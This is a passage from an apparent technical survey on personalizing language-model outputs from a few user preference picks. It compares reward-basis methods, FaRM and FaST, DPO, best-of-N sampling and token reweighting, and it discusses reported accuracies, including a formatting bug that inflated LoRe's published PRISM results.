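3. When a newcomer has made a few comparisons, the program keeps the functions fixed and fits only the newcomer's weights.

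With five functions, step 2 has to determine 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 shared numbers, which is far too many for one person's picks but feasible with thousands of people's. Step 3 has to determine only five. By a standard approximation, the prediction error that comes from estimating weights is proportional to the number of weights divided by the number of answers. Two weights estimated from five answers are then about as reliable as 20 weights estimated from 50, provided that the two functions capture the user's taste. (The approximation is for large samples, so it is only a rough guide here.)

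In LoRe, a user's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, which makes it hard to represent people with opposite tastes. With only one function, every user has a weight of 1, so the model predicts the same choices for everybody. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* shows this problem using simulated users who often disagree. With one function, LoRe predicted 51% of their choices between two responses, about the same as guessing, while a version that allows negative weights predicted 89%. LoRe did as well once it had two functions, because it could then learn a taste and its opposite separately.

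Learned functions are also harder to read than named features. Take the user with weights of 0.5 for humor and −0.3 for technical detail. Replace the two features with their sum and their difference, and give the user weights of 0.1 and 0.4. The score is

0.1 × (humor + detail) + 0.4 × (humor − detail) = 0.5 × humor − 0.3 × detail,

exactly as before. No amount of data can tell the program which pair of functions is the right one, so a single weight has no meaning on its own. A developer can still look at the responses with the highest and lowest scores on a function. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, had GPT-4 do this after they had separated the main directions in which the scores varied. It produced labels such as "Informal vs. Formal".

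Their method, PReF, also addresses a difficulty in training. FaRM's fit has no false peaks, but they can appear when the weights and the functions they multiply are both unknown, and the result may then depend on where the search begins. PReF starts from a singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table as the product of two small ones, and penalizes large weights. Without this starting point, the results varied much more from run to run. Adding a new user doesn't cause this problem, because the functions are fixed by then and finding the weights is an ordinary logistic regression.

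### Choosing comparisons by uncertainty

PReF can choose each comparison in the light of the newcomer's earlier answers. It uses a matrix much like the one that measured how informative a questionnaire is:

H = β × I + Σ p(1 − p) × d × dᵀ

In this formula, d lists the differences between the two responses on each function, p is the predicted probability that the user prefers one of them, and the sum runs over the comparisons so far. The term β × I adds a small positive number to each diagonal entry. The uncertainty about a new pair with differences d is proportional to √(dᵀH⁻¹d), and PReF selects the pair with the largest uncertainty for the next question.

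Suppose there are two functions, humor and technical detail, and β is 1. The user has compared two pairs of responses. In each pair, the responses were 2 points apart on humor and equal on technical detail, and the user was equally likely to choose either one. Each comparison adds 0.25 × 2² = 1 to the entry for humor, so the two comparisons raise it from 1 to 3. The entry for technical detail is still 1. The uncertainty is √(4/3) = 1.15 for another pair that differs only by 2 points on humor, and √4 = 2 for a pair that differs only by 2 points on technical detail. PReF therefore selects the pair that differs on technical detail next.

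Shenfeld and colleagues report that 15 comparisons chosen in this way were as good as more than 40 random ones. They didn't compare PReF with a well-designed fixed list, which would probably have come closer to matching it than the random comparisons did. A developer can also use the learned functions instead of named features to select questions for such a list.

The functions themselves are much easier to learn from a shared questionnaire. If only one person judges a pair of responses, the developer can't tell whether their choice reflects a quality that everybody likes or a personal taste. So Shenfeld and colleagues couldn't use PRISM as it was, since its participants wrote their own prompts. They had language models simulate users and add judgments until each prompt had 50. They also created a dataset, Attributes, with 84 simulated users, each with two traits, such as a liking for long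 answers.

### How many earlier users, and how different?

A developer who can afford 5,000 answers could ask 100 people 50 questions each or 500 people ten each. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, derived a bound that helps with this decision. It limits how far the average error on the training data can be from the average error over all users and contexts. When there are many people in the data, the bound is roughly proportional to

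√(W / number of answers + B / number of people)

where W is how much the error varies from answer to answer for the same person, and B is how much the average error varies between people. More answers from the same people reduce only the first term. If W and B are equal, going from 100 people to 500 with the same 5,000 answers cuts the bound by more than half.

Once people have answered enough questions to show a pattern, it makes sense to recruit more people rather than lengthen the list. By the formula, the best plan is to ask 5,000 people one question each, but one answer per person can't show which tastes go together, so the data would be no better than anonymous comparisons. The formula doesn't account for this because it bounds only how well the training error predicts the error for other people, and both errors can be high.

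Barreto and colleagues tested their own version of a reward basis, the reward-feature model, on simulated users. They computed 13 properties of each response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and each user either liked or disliked each property, giving 2¹³ = 8,192 possible users. The model learned its functions from about 61,000 training comparisons, without seeing the 13 properties. Given ten comparisons from each of 500 new users, a model with 32 functions predicted about 70% of their other choices. A perfect score was impossible because ten comparisons provide at most ten bits of information, and identifying one of 8,192 equally common users takes 13. The model adapted well with 30 comparisons, and further answers helped only slightly.

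One of the alternatives they tried is especially informative. They first trained a conventional reward model on everyone's choices without recording who had made them, and then fitted only its last layer to each new user. This did no better than the conventional model without any personalization. The reward-feature model has a similar last layer, but its training data included a label for each person. It seems that a model can discard the very qualities people disagree about if it learns from their combined choices. (Two large language models from 2024, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, also saw the ten comparisons in a prompt, and both did no better than chance.)

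Having many earlier users doesn't help if they all have the same taste. Suppose one user has weights of 0.5 for humor and −0.3 for technical detail, and another has 1 and −0.6. Both like humor and dislike technical detail in the same proportion. Now suppose the learned functions overrate a response by 3 points on humor and 5 on technical detail. The first user's score changes by 0.5 × 3 − 0.3 × 5 = 0, and the second user's by 1 × 3 − 0.6 × 5 = 0, so neither user's choices can expose the error. But for a new user with weights of 0.5 and 0.3, the score is 3 points too high.

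*Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, May 2026) gives a mathematical condition for when users differ enough. Their weights must cover every direction in which an error in the functions could change which response is best for someone. A simple check, which is sufficient but not necessary, uses the matrix made by multiplying each user's weights with each other in every combination and averaging the results over all users. If the determinant of this matrix is not zero, every error affects at least one user. For the two users above, the determinant is 0.625 × 0.225 − 0.375² = 0, so they fail. Adding the newcomer to the training data changes it to 0.5 × 0.18 − 0.2² = 0.05, so the three users pass.

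Kang applies the condition to a system that keeps learning while people use it, and measures regret, the score a user loses when the system ranks the wrong response first. If the condition holds, a simple method that always uses its current best estimate keeps total regret within a fixed limit. Otherwise, the total regret of any method in a broad class grows, in the worst case, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

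The theorem applies less directly to a fixed questionnaire because it covers a finite group of users who all contribute data, not people who arrive later. It also assumes that each user's favorite response leads all others by some minimum margin. According to Kang's abstract, the results for data collected in advance also depend on diversity, but the corresponding theorem doesn't include that condition. The main simulation had ten users who met the diversity condition, with one run for each of three settings and no comparison with users who didn't meet it. Still, as the two-user example illustrates, a developer whose pilot includes only engineers shouldn't expect the functions to work for children.

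### A better starting point

FaRM starts every user at zero, and a developer with earlier users can start at their average instead. Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, go a step further and search for the starting point from which a few answers lead to the best predictions. Their method is called Meta Reward Modeling. It takes 10% of an earlier user's training data and makes one adjustment,

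new weights = starting weights − step size × slope of the error,

and then tests the new weights on the other 90%. After doing this for a small group of users, it changes the starting weights and the two scoring functions to improve the results of those tests. Users whose choices are still hard to predict count more, so that the program doesn't neglect unusual tastes.

Cai and colleagues tested it on PRISM with 1,287 users, half of whom the program hadn't seen in training. From about three conversations per newcomer, it predicted 64.9% of their other choices. A single reward model for everybody predicted 64.2%. On a dataset in which 40 people compared summaries of posts from Reddit, with 50 answers from each newcomer, the figures were 69.0% and 67.8%. (The results are slightly better with a newer underlying reward model, but then the comparison isn't like for like.)

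It isn't clear how much of this small gain comes from personalization. The adjustment uses a procedure called Adam, whose first step changes each weight by about the step size, which was 0.001 on PRISM. Unless the scoring functions return very large numbers, this leaves everyone with nearly the same weights. But Cai and colleagues report that accuracy for newcomers improved with more examples, which suggests the step has some effect.

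Reported accuracy was only 38% for the tenth of newcomers with the worst results. Much of this could be bad luck rather than a sign that the model gets these users' tastes backwards. If every user had 15 test comparisons and the model had a 65% chance of getting each one right, the worst tenth of users would still average about 43%.

A single starting point can be a poor compromise when users want opposite things. In *Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency*, Yang, Yuan and Yang (2026) sort users into groups and learn a starting point for each group. They group users by which of their goals the current model serves worst, weighted by how much each goal matters to them. In a preliminary test with 15 users and 20 examples each, training on each user's examples alone scored 0.728 on a combined measure of helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness, and using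 shared starting points raised the score to 0.820.

A short questionnaire could easily include twenty examples, but the setting differs in that users state how they want to balance goals the developer has named, whereas in PPALLI the developer has to infer this from picks. A developer could borrow the idea of grouping by fitting FaRM to the earlier users and then grouping those with similar weights, though with only a few hundred users, each group would be small.

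### Reading the picks without fitting

Other methods avoid fitting a model to each new user. The developer trains one network on many earlier users to predict the rest of a user's choices from a few of them. Given a new user's choices, the network can make predictions immediately. Neural processes are networks of this kind that learn to turn a small set of examples into predictions, usually with a measure of uncertainty. Variational Preference Learning (VPL) first condenses the choices into a list of numbers that describes the user, while a method called GPO lets the network use every choice directly when it makes a prediction.

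FSPO (few-shot preference optimization) applies the idea to the model that writes the responses. Cai and colleagues describe it as a combination of DPO and meta-learning (training a model to adapt quickly). It uses data from synthetic users, and Yang and colleagues warn that synthetic data may miss subtle preferences in style and tone.

These methods are convenient because a newcomer's model is ready as soon as they have answered, but they seem to make less use of additional answers. On the Attributes dataset, VPL scored 78% with five answers from a newcomer and 80% with either ten or 20. PReF, which fits weights, scored 77%, 83% and 85% with the same numbers of answers. Shenfeld and colleagues label these figures as win rates in one place and as a measure of prediction in another, so only the trend is safe to use. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues found that GPO scored 64.2% for newcomers, VPL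 64.0% and the single reward model for everybody 64.2%.

### How much of the gain is personal?

LoRe's score on PRISM, the most impressive result in this area, has not held up. Bose and colleagues reported that LoRe predicted 71% of new users' choices from about four examples each, 10 points more than a single reward model. *Reward Basis Decomposition* traces the problem to the published code, which stored the chosen response as plain text and the rejected one as a list. The rejected response therefore reached the model with extra brackets and quotation marks, so the model could identify the chosen one by its punctuation. In that paper's own runs, correcting the formatting reduced accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from. The paper also reports that the LoRe team privately confirmed that the bug had affected the published figures.

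The table compares the original results with later ones. All figures are for newcomers choosing between two responses, so guessing would score 50%.

| Method | Reported by | Data | What users judged | Answers per newcomer | Personalized | One model for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | Bose and colleagues | PersonalLLM, simulated users | Responses from a common pool | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
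| LoRe | Bose and colleagues | Reddit summaries, real people | Posts written by others | 50 | 66.2% | 60.0% |
| LoRe, rerun | Cai and colleagues | Reddit summaries, real people | Posts written by others | 50 | 68.6% | 67.8% |
| LoRe | Bose and colleagues | PRISM, real people | Their own conversations | About 4 | 71.0% (bug) | 61.0% |
| LoRe, rerun | Cai and colleagues | PRISM, real people | Their own conversations | About 3 conversations | 63.1% | 64.2% |
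| Meta Reward Modeling | Cai and colleagues | PRISM, real people | Their own conversations | About 3 conversations | 64.9% | 64.2% |

The remaining large gain is for simulated users. Their weights for PersonalLLM's ten reward models were never negative and added up to 1, which matches LoRe's assumption about people. Each comparison was also between the user's favorite and least favorite of eight responses, which makes the choice easy to predict. The 93.3% result shows that the method works when its assumptions hold, but it is little evidence that they hold for real people.

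A gain over an existing reward model may have nothing to do with personal taste. The new model may simply have learned more about what people like in general. To separate the two effects, *Reward Basis Decomposition* splits each user's weights into the population's weights and a personal deviation:

weights of user u = shared weights + deviation of user u

The researchers fitted the full model to 200 users of Community Alignment, a dataset of conversations in which people chose the responses they preferred. A typical user had made 225 comparisons. The model beat the existing reward model by 3 points. Setting all the deviations to zero, which leaves one reward model for everybody, changed its accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, so the improvement came from the shared part. The result was the same for the users with the most data, who had made at least 250 comparisons.

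They then fitted the shared part to 140 of the users and tried to personalize it for the other 60:

| Comparisons from each newcomer | Shared weights only | With a fitted deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% |

Personalization never helped, although most of the differences were within the margin of error. To check that their method could find personal tastes, the researchers ran it on 60 simulated users who judged the same set of responses. On one split of the data, a single set of weights for everybody predicted 52% of the choices, while each user's own weights predicted 91%. They also added an artificial taste to the PRISM data, dividing users into two opposing camps, and fifteen comparisons per user were enough to detect it.

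In both checks, the researchers built the artificial tastes from the same lists of 4,096 numbers that their model uses to describe responses, so those numbers were certain to capture the tastes. The numbers may not capture real tastes, because they come from a reward model trained on pooled preferences, and Barreto and colleagues found that features learned without distinguishing between users were useless for personalization. LoRe and Meta Reward Modeling mostly rely on such numbers too. The analysis would be worth repeating with a model trained from the beginning on data labeled by user.

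Conversations also reveal little about personal taste. When one response is correct and the other is wrong, nearly everyone prefers the same one, so the shared weights predict most choices. A questionnaire like ELIP avoids this problem because its options differ mainly in style and its users have opposite tastes. The disappointing results on PRISM and Community Alignment may not apply to a fixed questionnaire. But the encouraging results on common items come almost entirely from simulated users, whose tastes are unusually consistent.

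PReF provides the main evidence from real people who judged ready-made responses. Shenfeld and colleagues learned the scoring functions from the simulated users in Attributes and then recruited 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 comparisons for fitting and 15 for testing. The test comparisons paired a response from GPT-4o with a version personalized for that volunteer. Volunteers preferred the personalized version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). This suggests that a developer could start with functions learned from simulated users and replace them once enough real people have answered. However, nobody compared the personalized responses with ones written for the average volunteer, so PReF may partly have just made GPT-4o's responses better for everyone.

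### Pooling answers to a fixed questionnaire

A developer can check whether personal weights improve predictions before relying on them. In a pilot, a few hundred people answer all 50 questions. The developer then treats some of them as newcomers and predicts each newcomer's held-out picks using, in turn, the average weights, the newcomer's own fitted weights, and the weights of another user chosen at random. If the newcomer's own weights do no better than the other user's, they capture nothing specific to that person. In *Reward Basis Decomposition*, the difference between these two was about 40 points for simulated users and about zero on both datasets of real conversations.

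If personalization brings a gain, the developer can ask newcomers fewer questions. Ten ELIP questions would take about five minutes to read instead of 25. The pilot shows how much this reduces accuracy. It can also help the developer choose the number of scoring functions. In PReF's tests on PRISM with added simulated judgments, going beyond about six functions brought little improvement when each newcomer gave 40 answers. The singular values, which measure how much of the table each further function explains, also leveled off at roughly six. Cai and colleagues needed only two functions on the original PRISM data, perhaps because it has too few answers per person to support more.

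With a few dozen earlier users, it is safer to keep FaRM's named features and change only the penalty. Instead of pulling every weight toward zero, the program can pull it toward the average of the earlier users:

penalty = strength × Σ (user's weight − average weight)²

A newcomer who has answered nothing gets the average model, and each answer moves them away from it. The developer can choose the strength of the pull toward the average in the pilot, by trying several values and keeping the one that best predicts newcomers' held-out picks. If the best value is so high that everyone ends up with nearly the same weights, the questionnaire isn't revealing personal tastes. If it is close to zero, the earlier users' average helps little and newcomers need to answer more questions. This version can't discover a taste that GPT-4o didn't name, but the developer can still read the weights and can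 add learned functions later, when more people have answered.

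## Changing what the model writes

With FaRM or a reward basis, a developer can score any response for a particular user, but the language model still writes the same answers for everyone. The developer can change this by putting the user's picks in the prompt, fine-tuning the model, having it write several responses and keeping the best, or shifting the probabilities of tokens while it writes. Thonet and colleagues tested the first three on the same small model, Llama-3.2-3B, so the results are easy to compare.

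### Putting the picks in the prompt

Thonet and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt:

- Retrieved examples: for each new question, a program finds the five most similar questions on the questionnaire and adds them to the prompt with the user's picks.
- All examples: the prompt contains every training question with the user's pick.
- Inferred description: the model reads all the picks, writes a description of the user and then answers the new question with that description in view.

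Retrieval suits tastes that depend on the topic. The nurse in the earlier example enjoys jokes about bridges but not about drug doses. If the questionnaire includes a medical question, retrieval will find it when she asks about a dose. For a taste that applies everywhere, such as brevity, five retrieved picks provide less evidence than all fifty.

An inferred description is short, and the user can read and correct it, but small models are bad at writing one. *WikiPersonas* (Tang, Akyürek and colleagues, 2025) had language models describe 50 famous people, without being told their names, from a few responses that each person would supposedly prefer. It compared these descriptions with reference descriptions that GPT-4 wrote knowing who the people were. On a measure of shared words, where 1 is a perfect match, a seven-billion-parameter model's descriptions scored 0.23 against the right person's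 reference and 0.22 against a random person's, so they contained almost nothing personal. GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.29 and 0.26, a larger but still small difference.

Retrieval and description can also work together. *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Gao and colleagues, in which a language model learned from edits to its drafts. GPT-4 simulated the users and made the edits. The drafts needed the least editing when the model retrieved relevant examples and inferred the user's preferences before writing. Thonet and colleagues didn't test this combination.

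Their prompts also leave out the rejected options. For example, the prompt for user AAA includes the playful response AAA picked on civil engineering, but not the formal definition AAA rejected. This probably loses some information, although Tang and colleagues saw no improvement in preliminary experiments when they added rejected responses to their prompts.

### Fine-tuning on the picks

The simplest way to fine-tune is to train directly on the questionnaire. For one ELIP user, this provides 50 examples for supervised fine-tuning or 150 pairs for DPO. Thonet and colleagues made ten passes over the data with each method.

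Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate every pick, even when the user chose the least bad of four poor options. It also teaches the model habits unrelated to the user. GPT-4o wrote all the options on ELIP, for example, so a model trained to imitate the picks will start to write like GPT-4o. DPO has less of this problem because it compares each pick with the rejected options, so whatever all four have in common largely cancels out. DPO can also learn from a least bad pick, since it requires only that the user preferred that option to the others.

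With either technique, the model learns only from responses already on the questionnaire. No response to the civil engineering question is simple, funny and short all at once, so neither technique can show the model what AAA would like to read there.

### Choosing the best of several responses

A developer with a reward model can use it on questions outside the questionnaire. In best-of-N sampling, the language model writes N responses to the user's question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. Thonet and colleagues used ten responses and raised the model's temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, so that the responses would vary more.

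The result depends on what the ten responses include. Suppose 2% of the model's responses to a question are funny. The probability that at least one of ten is funny is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. Raising it to 90% would take 114 responses.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) argue in *Rethinking Personalized Generation* that a model's candidate outputs usually include good ones, and that the hard part is recognizing them. They used nine datasets of texts written by users, such as headlines, and scored each candidate by how many words it shared with the user's own text. When they picked the candidate with the highest score, results kept improving as the number of candidates grew to 64. Picking with general-purpose reward models captured less than 12% of the possible improvement on eight of the nine datasets.

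The possible improvement is probably smaller than it looks. The highest of 64 imperfect scores is partly luck, and a second measure of word overlap ranked the same candidate first only 12% to 37% of the time. The prompts also contained information about the user, so the candidates were already somewhat personalized before selection. Thonet and colleagues sampled from a model that was given no information about the user, which gave FaRM less to choose from. A developer could easily combine the two approaches by putting an inferred description in the prompt and using FaRM to choose among the results.

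Selection can take a lot of computation because FaRM needs 20 feature scores for each candidate, or 200 for every question the user asks. Ma and colleagues avoid most of this computation with a small network that uses numbers the language model has already computed while writing. The network scores candidates about 10,000 times faster than an eight-billion-parameter reward model. They trained it on texts that users had written, which a questionnaire doesn't provide, but a developer could try training a similar network to predict FaRM's feature scores.

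### Repeated sampling and tuning

FaST, the full method of Thonet and colleagues, uses the reward model during training instead of every time the user asks something. It works in rounds:

1. The language model writes new responses to each training context on the questionnaire.
2. A program adds the best response so far. In the first round, this is the user's own pick, and in later rounds it is the winner of the previous round.
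3. FaRM scores and ranks all the candidates for each context.
4. The developer fine-tunes the language model on the ranking.
5. The updated model starts the next round, for five rounds in all.

Step 4 comes in two versions. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) uses ten new responses per context and applies supervised fine-tuning to the winners. Online DPO uses two new responses and trains on pairs of a higher-ranked and a lower-ranked one. ("Online" means that the pairs come from the model's latest responses instead of a fixed dataset.)

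Each round makes the next search easier. If training on the winners raises the share of funny responses from 2% to 10%, the probability that ten responses include a funny one rises from 18% to 65%. Keeping the previous winner also ensures that the best score for each training context never falls.

FaST needs only the ranking of the candidates. A few consistent answers can make a user's weights far too large, which inflates the scores but doesn't change the ranking. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm for RLHF, uses the scores themselves, so inflated scores can make training unstable. PPO also has to train extra parameters to predict rewards, and it needed two GPUs where the other methods needed one.

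Because RFT uses only the ranking, it trains on the top candidate even when all ten are almost equally good. In that case, the top candidate's lead may be only noise in the feature scores. A developer could leave out contexts where the lead is very small.

FaST struggles when the model never writes what the user wants. A formula that Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Drift*, take from earlier work on reinforcement learning shows why. If the aim is to raise the average score without moving too far from the original model, the best new probability of a response is proportional to

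original probability × exp(score / β),

where a larger β keeps the model closer to the original. Suppose β is 0.5 and funny responses score 2 points higher than the rest. Their odds rise by a factor of exp(4), or about 55. If 1% of the original responses were funny, 36% of the new ones will be. But if the figure was one in a million, it is still only about 55 in a million, and if it was zero, it stays at zero.

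FaST doesn't follow this formula exactly, but it has a similar limit, since FaRM can only rank the responses it is given. A model with three billion parameters may not produce a good joke for structural engineers in ten attempts, and raising the temperature further may produce nonsense instead of wit. The user's own pick helps in the first round, as long as it has the missing quality. For future work, Thonet and colleagues suggest asking the model to write all the candidates as one list and to make them different. A developer could also add candidates from a stronger model.

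### Results with a small model

To compare the methods, Thonet and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini read each user's profile and grade the responses to held-out contexts from 0 to 5. The table shows how much each method gained over the unpersonalized model, averaged over DnD and ELIP except where stated. It also shows how often GPT-4o-mini preferred a method's response to the unpersonalized one and to the option the simulated user had picked.

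| Method | Average gain | Gain on DnD | Gain on ELIP | Wins against unpersonalized model | Wins against user's pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved examples | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 66.3% | 35.4% |
| All examples | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 70.0% | 39.7% |
| Inferred description | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 74.8% | 47.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.41 | 69.0% | 41.1% |
| DPO | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 75.3% | 50.0% |
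| Best of 10, conventional reward model | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 57.8% | 31.6% |
| RFT, conventional reward model | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 74.2% | 48.4% |
| Best of 10, FaRM | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 64.4% | 34.6% |
| FaST with online DPO | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 77.8% | 56.2% |
| FaST with RFT | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 77.1% | 53.1% |

Best-of-N did worst, even though it used the same reward models as the iterative methods. With FaRM, tuning on the winners for five rounds more than doubled the gain from choosing the best of ten candidates. This suggests that best-of-N was limited mainly by a shortage of good candidates, not by how accurately FaRM scored them.

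PPO with a conventional reward model gained 0.34 on DnD but only 0.08 on ELIP. Thonet and colleagues then decided not to try PPO with FaRM.

FaST's advantage over a conventional reward model appears mostly on DnD. In direct comparisons, RFT with FaRM beat RFT with the conventional model about 60% of the time on DnD and about 50% on ELIP. So on ELIP, FaRM's features made the reward model easier to understand but did little to improve the final text.

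Plain DPO also did very well on ELIP. It won 75.8% of comparisons with the unpersonalized model, while FaST won 73.8% with RFT and 73.4% with online DPO. Against the users' own picks, DPO won 52.8%, FaST with RFT 47.3%, and FaST with online DPO 50.2%. These win rates have standard errors of roughly 1.5 to 2.5 points, so most of the differences could be chance, though DPO's 5.5-point lead over RFT may be real. DPO possibly did well because it trains on the full text of the responses and can learn a preference for short ones, while FaRM had no feature for length on ELIP. DPO did much worse on DnD, where it gained 0.32, compared with 0.48 for FaST with online DPO. An Elo ranking, which combines comparisons between all the methods, put DPO second on ELIP but 14th out of 15 on DnD.

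DPO is also much simpler, since it needs no features, scoring or new responses. A developer should probably try it first and move on to FaST if the results on held-out contexts are disappointing.

The paper's sample responses call for some caution. When the small model inferred a description of AAA and then explained civil engineering, it mentioned "tunnels that go under rivers" and repeated most of the rest of Response 4. It had almost certainly seen Response 4 in its prompt, so the question was probably one of the training contexts. FaST's answer for AAA, about "superhighways, bridges, and skyscrapers", is simple and, at 24 words, shorter than the unpersonalized answer, but it isn't particularly funny.

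Two further experiments suggest that FaST can run on modest hardware. When Thonet and colleagues used LoRA instead of training the whole model, the average score of FaST with RFT rose from 3.55 to 3.62 on DnD and fell from 3.26 to 3.17 on ELIP. RFT with a conventional reward model lost more on ELIP, dropping from 3.18 to 2.95. They also repeated the main test on a model with only one billion parameters:

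| Model | DnD | ELIP |
|---|---|---|
| 1B, unpersonalized | 3.07 | 2.33 |
| 1B, FaST with RFT | 3.53 | 2.98 |
| 3B, unpersonalized | 3.09 | 2.69 |
| 3B, FaST with RFT | 3.55 | 3.26 |

The personalized small model beat the unpersonalized larger one on both datasets. On DnD, where a response is a single sentence about what the character does, model size made almost no difference.

### Reweighting tokens while the model writes

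Drift, Kim and colleagues' method, changes the text without training any model. It describes a user by weights on attributes such as "emotional" or "concise", much as FaRM does with its features, but it measures the attributes differently. A small language model calculates a response's probability after the prompt "You are an AI assistant" and again after "You are an emotional AI assistant". The response's score for emotion is the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first.

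To find the weights, a program takes each attribute, subtracts the scores of the rejected responses from those of the preferred ones, and adds up the differences. It then scales the totals so that their squares add up to 1. If the totals are 8 for humor and −6 for technical detail, the weights are 0.8 and −0.6. The result has the same direction as the first step of a FaRM-style fit that starts from zero weights and uses the same scores. This method is fast, but it ignores overlap between attributes. If "funny" and "playful" measure almost the same thing, both get a full weight, so humor is counted twice and the user gets too many jokes. A complete fit would divide the weight between them.

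The weights then affect every token. Suppose that a large model has written "Civil engineers are the" and is choosing between "professionals" and "superheroes". Before a language model turns its scores for possible tokens into probabilities, a program can add to them. In this invented example, β is 1:

| | "professionals" | "superheroes" |
|---|---|---|
| Large model's score | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Effect of the humor prompt on the small model's score, times 0.8 | −0.5 × 0.8 = −0.4 | 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 |
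| Effect of the technical prompt on the small model's score, times −0.6 | 1.0 × −0.6 = −0.6 | −0.5 × −0.6 = 0.3 |
| New score | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Probability before | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Probability after | 0.38 | 0.62 |

Small shifts in token probabilities compound over a whole response. If each of 20 tokens becomes 1.5 times as likely, the full sequence becomes more than 3,000 times as likely. Drift can therefore reach responses that would almost never turn up among ten samples. Strong shifts can make the text less natural, however, and Xie and colleagues describe balancing reward and fluency as a major challenge for reward-guided decoding.

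Kim and colleagues started with 41 attributes and kept the seven with the largest weights for writing. The small model therefore runs eight times for every token, once for each attribute and once for the plain prompt. The developer also needs the large model's token scores, which companies selling access to a model often don't provide.

Thonet and colleagues didn't test Drift, so it is hard to say how it compares with FaST. Kim and colleagues evaluated Drift on invented users and on six PRISM participants who each supplied more than 50 pairs. They report that it outperformed conventional methods with 50 to 100 examples, but six real people are too few to show how well it would work for a large population.

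Token reweighting could also allow a small model tuned with FaST to be used to personalize a larger one. Xie and colleagues describe proxy-tuning, which takes the difference between a small model's token scores before and after fine-tuning and adds it to a larger model's scores. A developer could tune a one-billion-parameter model for each user and use it to adjust the output of a much larger shared model, provided that both models use the same tokens.

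### Could a strong model replace fine-tuning?

Thonet and colleagues included two oracles, which use information that a real system wouldn't have. One returns the option that GPT-4o picked for a held-out context after reading the user's profile. It gained 0.48, slightly less than FaST with RFT, so FaST's new responses were about as suitable as the best ready-made ones. In the other, mentioned earlier, GPT-4o wrote its own responses from the profile and gained 0.82. These responses won 94.9% of comparisons with the unpersonalized model and 83.5% of those with the user's pick.

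Giving Llama-3.2-3B the profile and testing GPT-4o without it would show how much of the oracle's 0.31-point lead over FaST came from knowing the profile and how much from using a stronger model. If Llama also gained about 0.8 with the profile, FaST's main weakness would be that it learns too little about the user from the picks. If GPT-4o already scored well above Llama without the profile, much of the gap would come from better writing. The oracle was also given the same profile that GPT-4o-mini used for grading, so it did not have to infer the user's preferences.

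A real developer would have to give the strong model the user's picks instead of the profile. This would probably work well on ELIP, because there are only eight profiles and a strong model could recognize most of them from a page of picks. It is less certain to work for subtler tastes, because the two large models that Barreto and colleagues prompted with a user's comparisons did no better than chance. But those users cared about properties such as the number of adverbs, the models were given only ten comparisons, and both models date from 2024.

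The largest recent test with real people favored fine-tuning. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 participants back two years after they had rated responses for PRISM. Each person talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which:

- an ordinary version of Llama-3.1 with eight billion parameters
- the same model after DPO on everyone's pooled ratings
- the same model after a personalized form of DPO, which also learned a list of numbers for each user, equivalent to ten extra tokens in the prompt
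- an ordinary Llama model, with eight or 70 billion parameters, whose prompt contained either the person's demographic details alone or those details with a summary by GPT-4o of their stated preferences and past conversations

People preferred both fine-tuned models to the prompted one, although prompting used 38 times as many tokens. The four kinds of prompt gave nearly the same results, so neither the larger model nor the richer summary helped much.

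This is good evidence against relying on a prompt with models of that generation. However, the personalized model was only slightly better than the one trained on pooled ratings, so most of the advantage of fine-tuning came from learning what people in general reward, including longer and more flattering answers, rather than individual tastes. To compare the two ways of personalizing, Kirk and colleagues would have needed a fifth model that combined pooled training with a summary of the user in the prompt. The experiment also didn't use a questionnaire with shared options, and the prompted models are much weaker than the best models of 2026.

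A small model may also need training before it can use a description well. When Tang and colleagues gave a seven-billion-parameter model descriptions inferred by GPT-4, its average win rate against the other versions they tested fell from 48% to 42%. They then trained a shared model on many people's preferences, with each person's description in the prompt. For people outside its training data, this model won 47% of the time without a description and 63% with one. The comparison used only about 100 questions and GPT-4 as the judge, but a 16-point difference is unlikely to be pure noise. Companies already train their assistants to follow written instructions about style, so a strong model may not need this extra step.

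A written summary of FaRM's weights could mislead the model. AAA's weight for precision is −0.27, and a model told that the user dislikes precision might write something vague or wrong. Grog's largest weight is for risk assessment, so a summary would present the reckless barbarian as a careful planner. In FaRM, his negative weights for caution and self-preservation offset this, but a model that reads a list of traits won't add up the weights. It would be safer to have the strong model infer a description of the user from their picks and the options they rejected, and then use FaRM to choose among several of its responses.

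A developer with access to a strong model should therefore start with a prompt and fine-tune only if doing so clearly helps on held-out contexts. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a small model that has to run on the user's own device. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that training-based personalization needs a lot of data, can overfit and costs much more than prompting. FaST's results with 50 picks weaken the objection about data but not the one about cost.

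### The cost of one model, one adapter or one prompt

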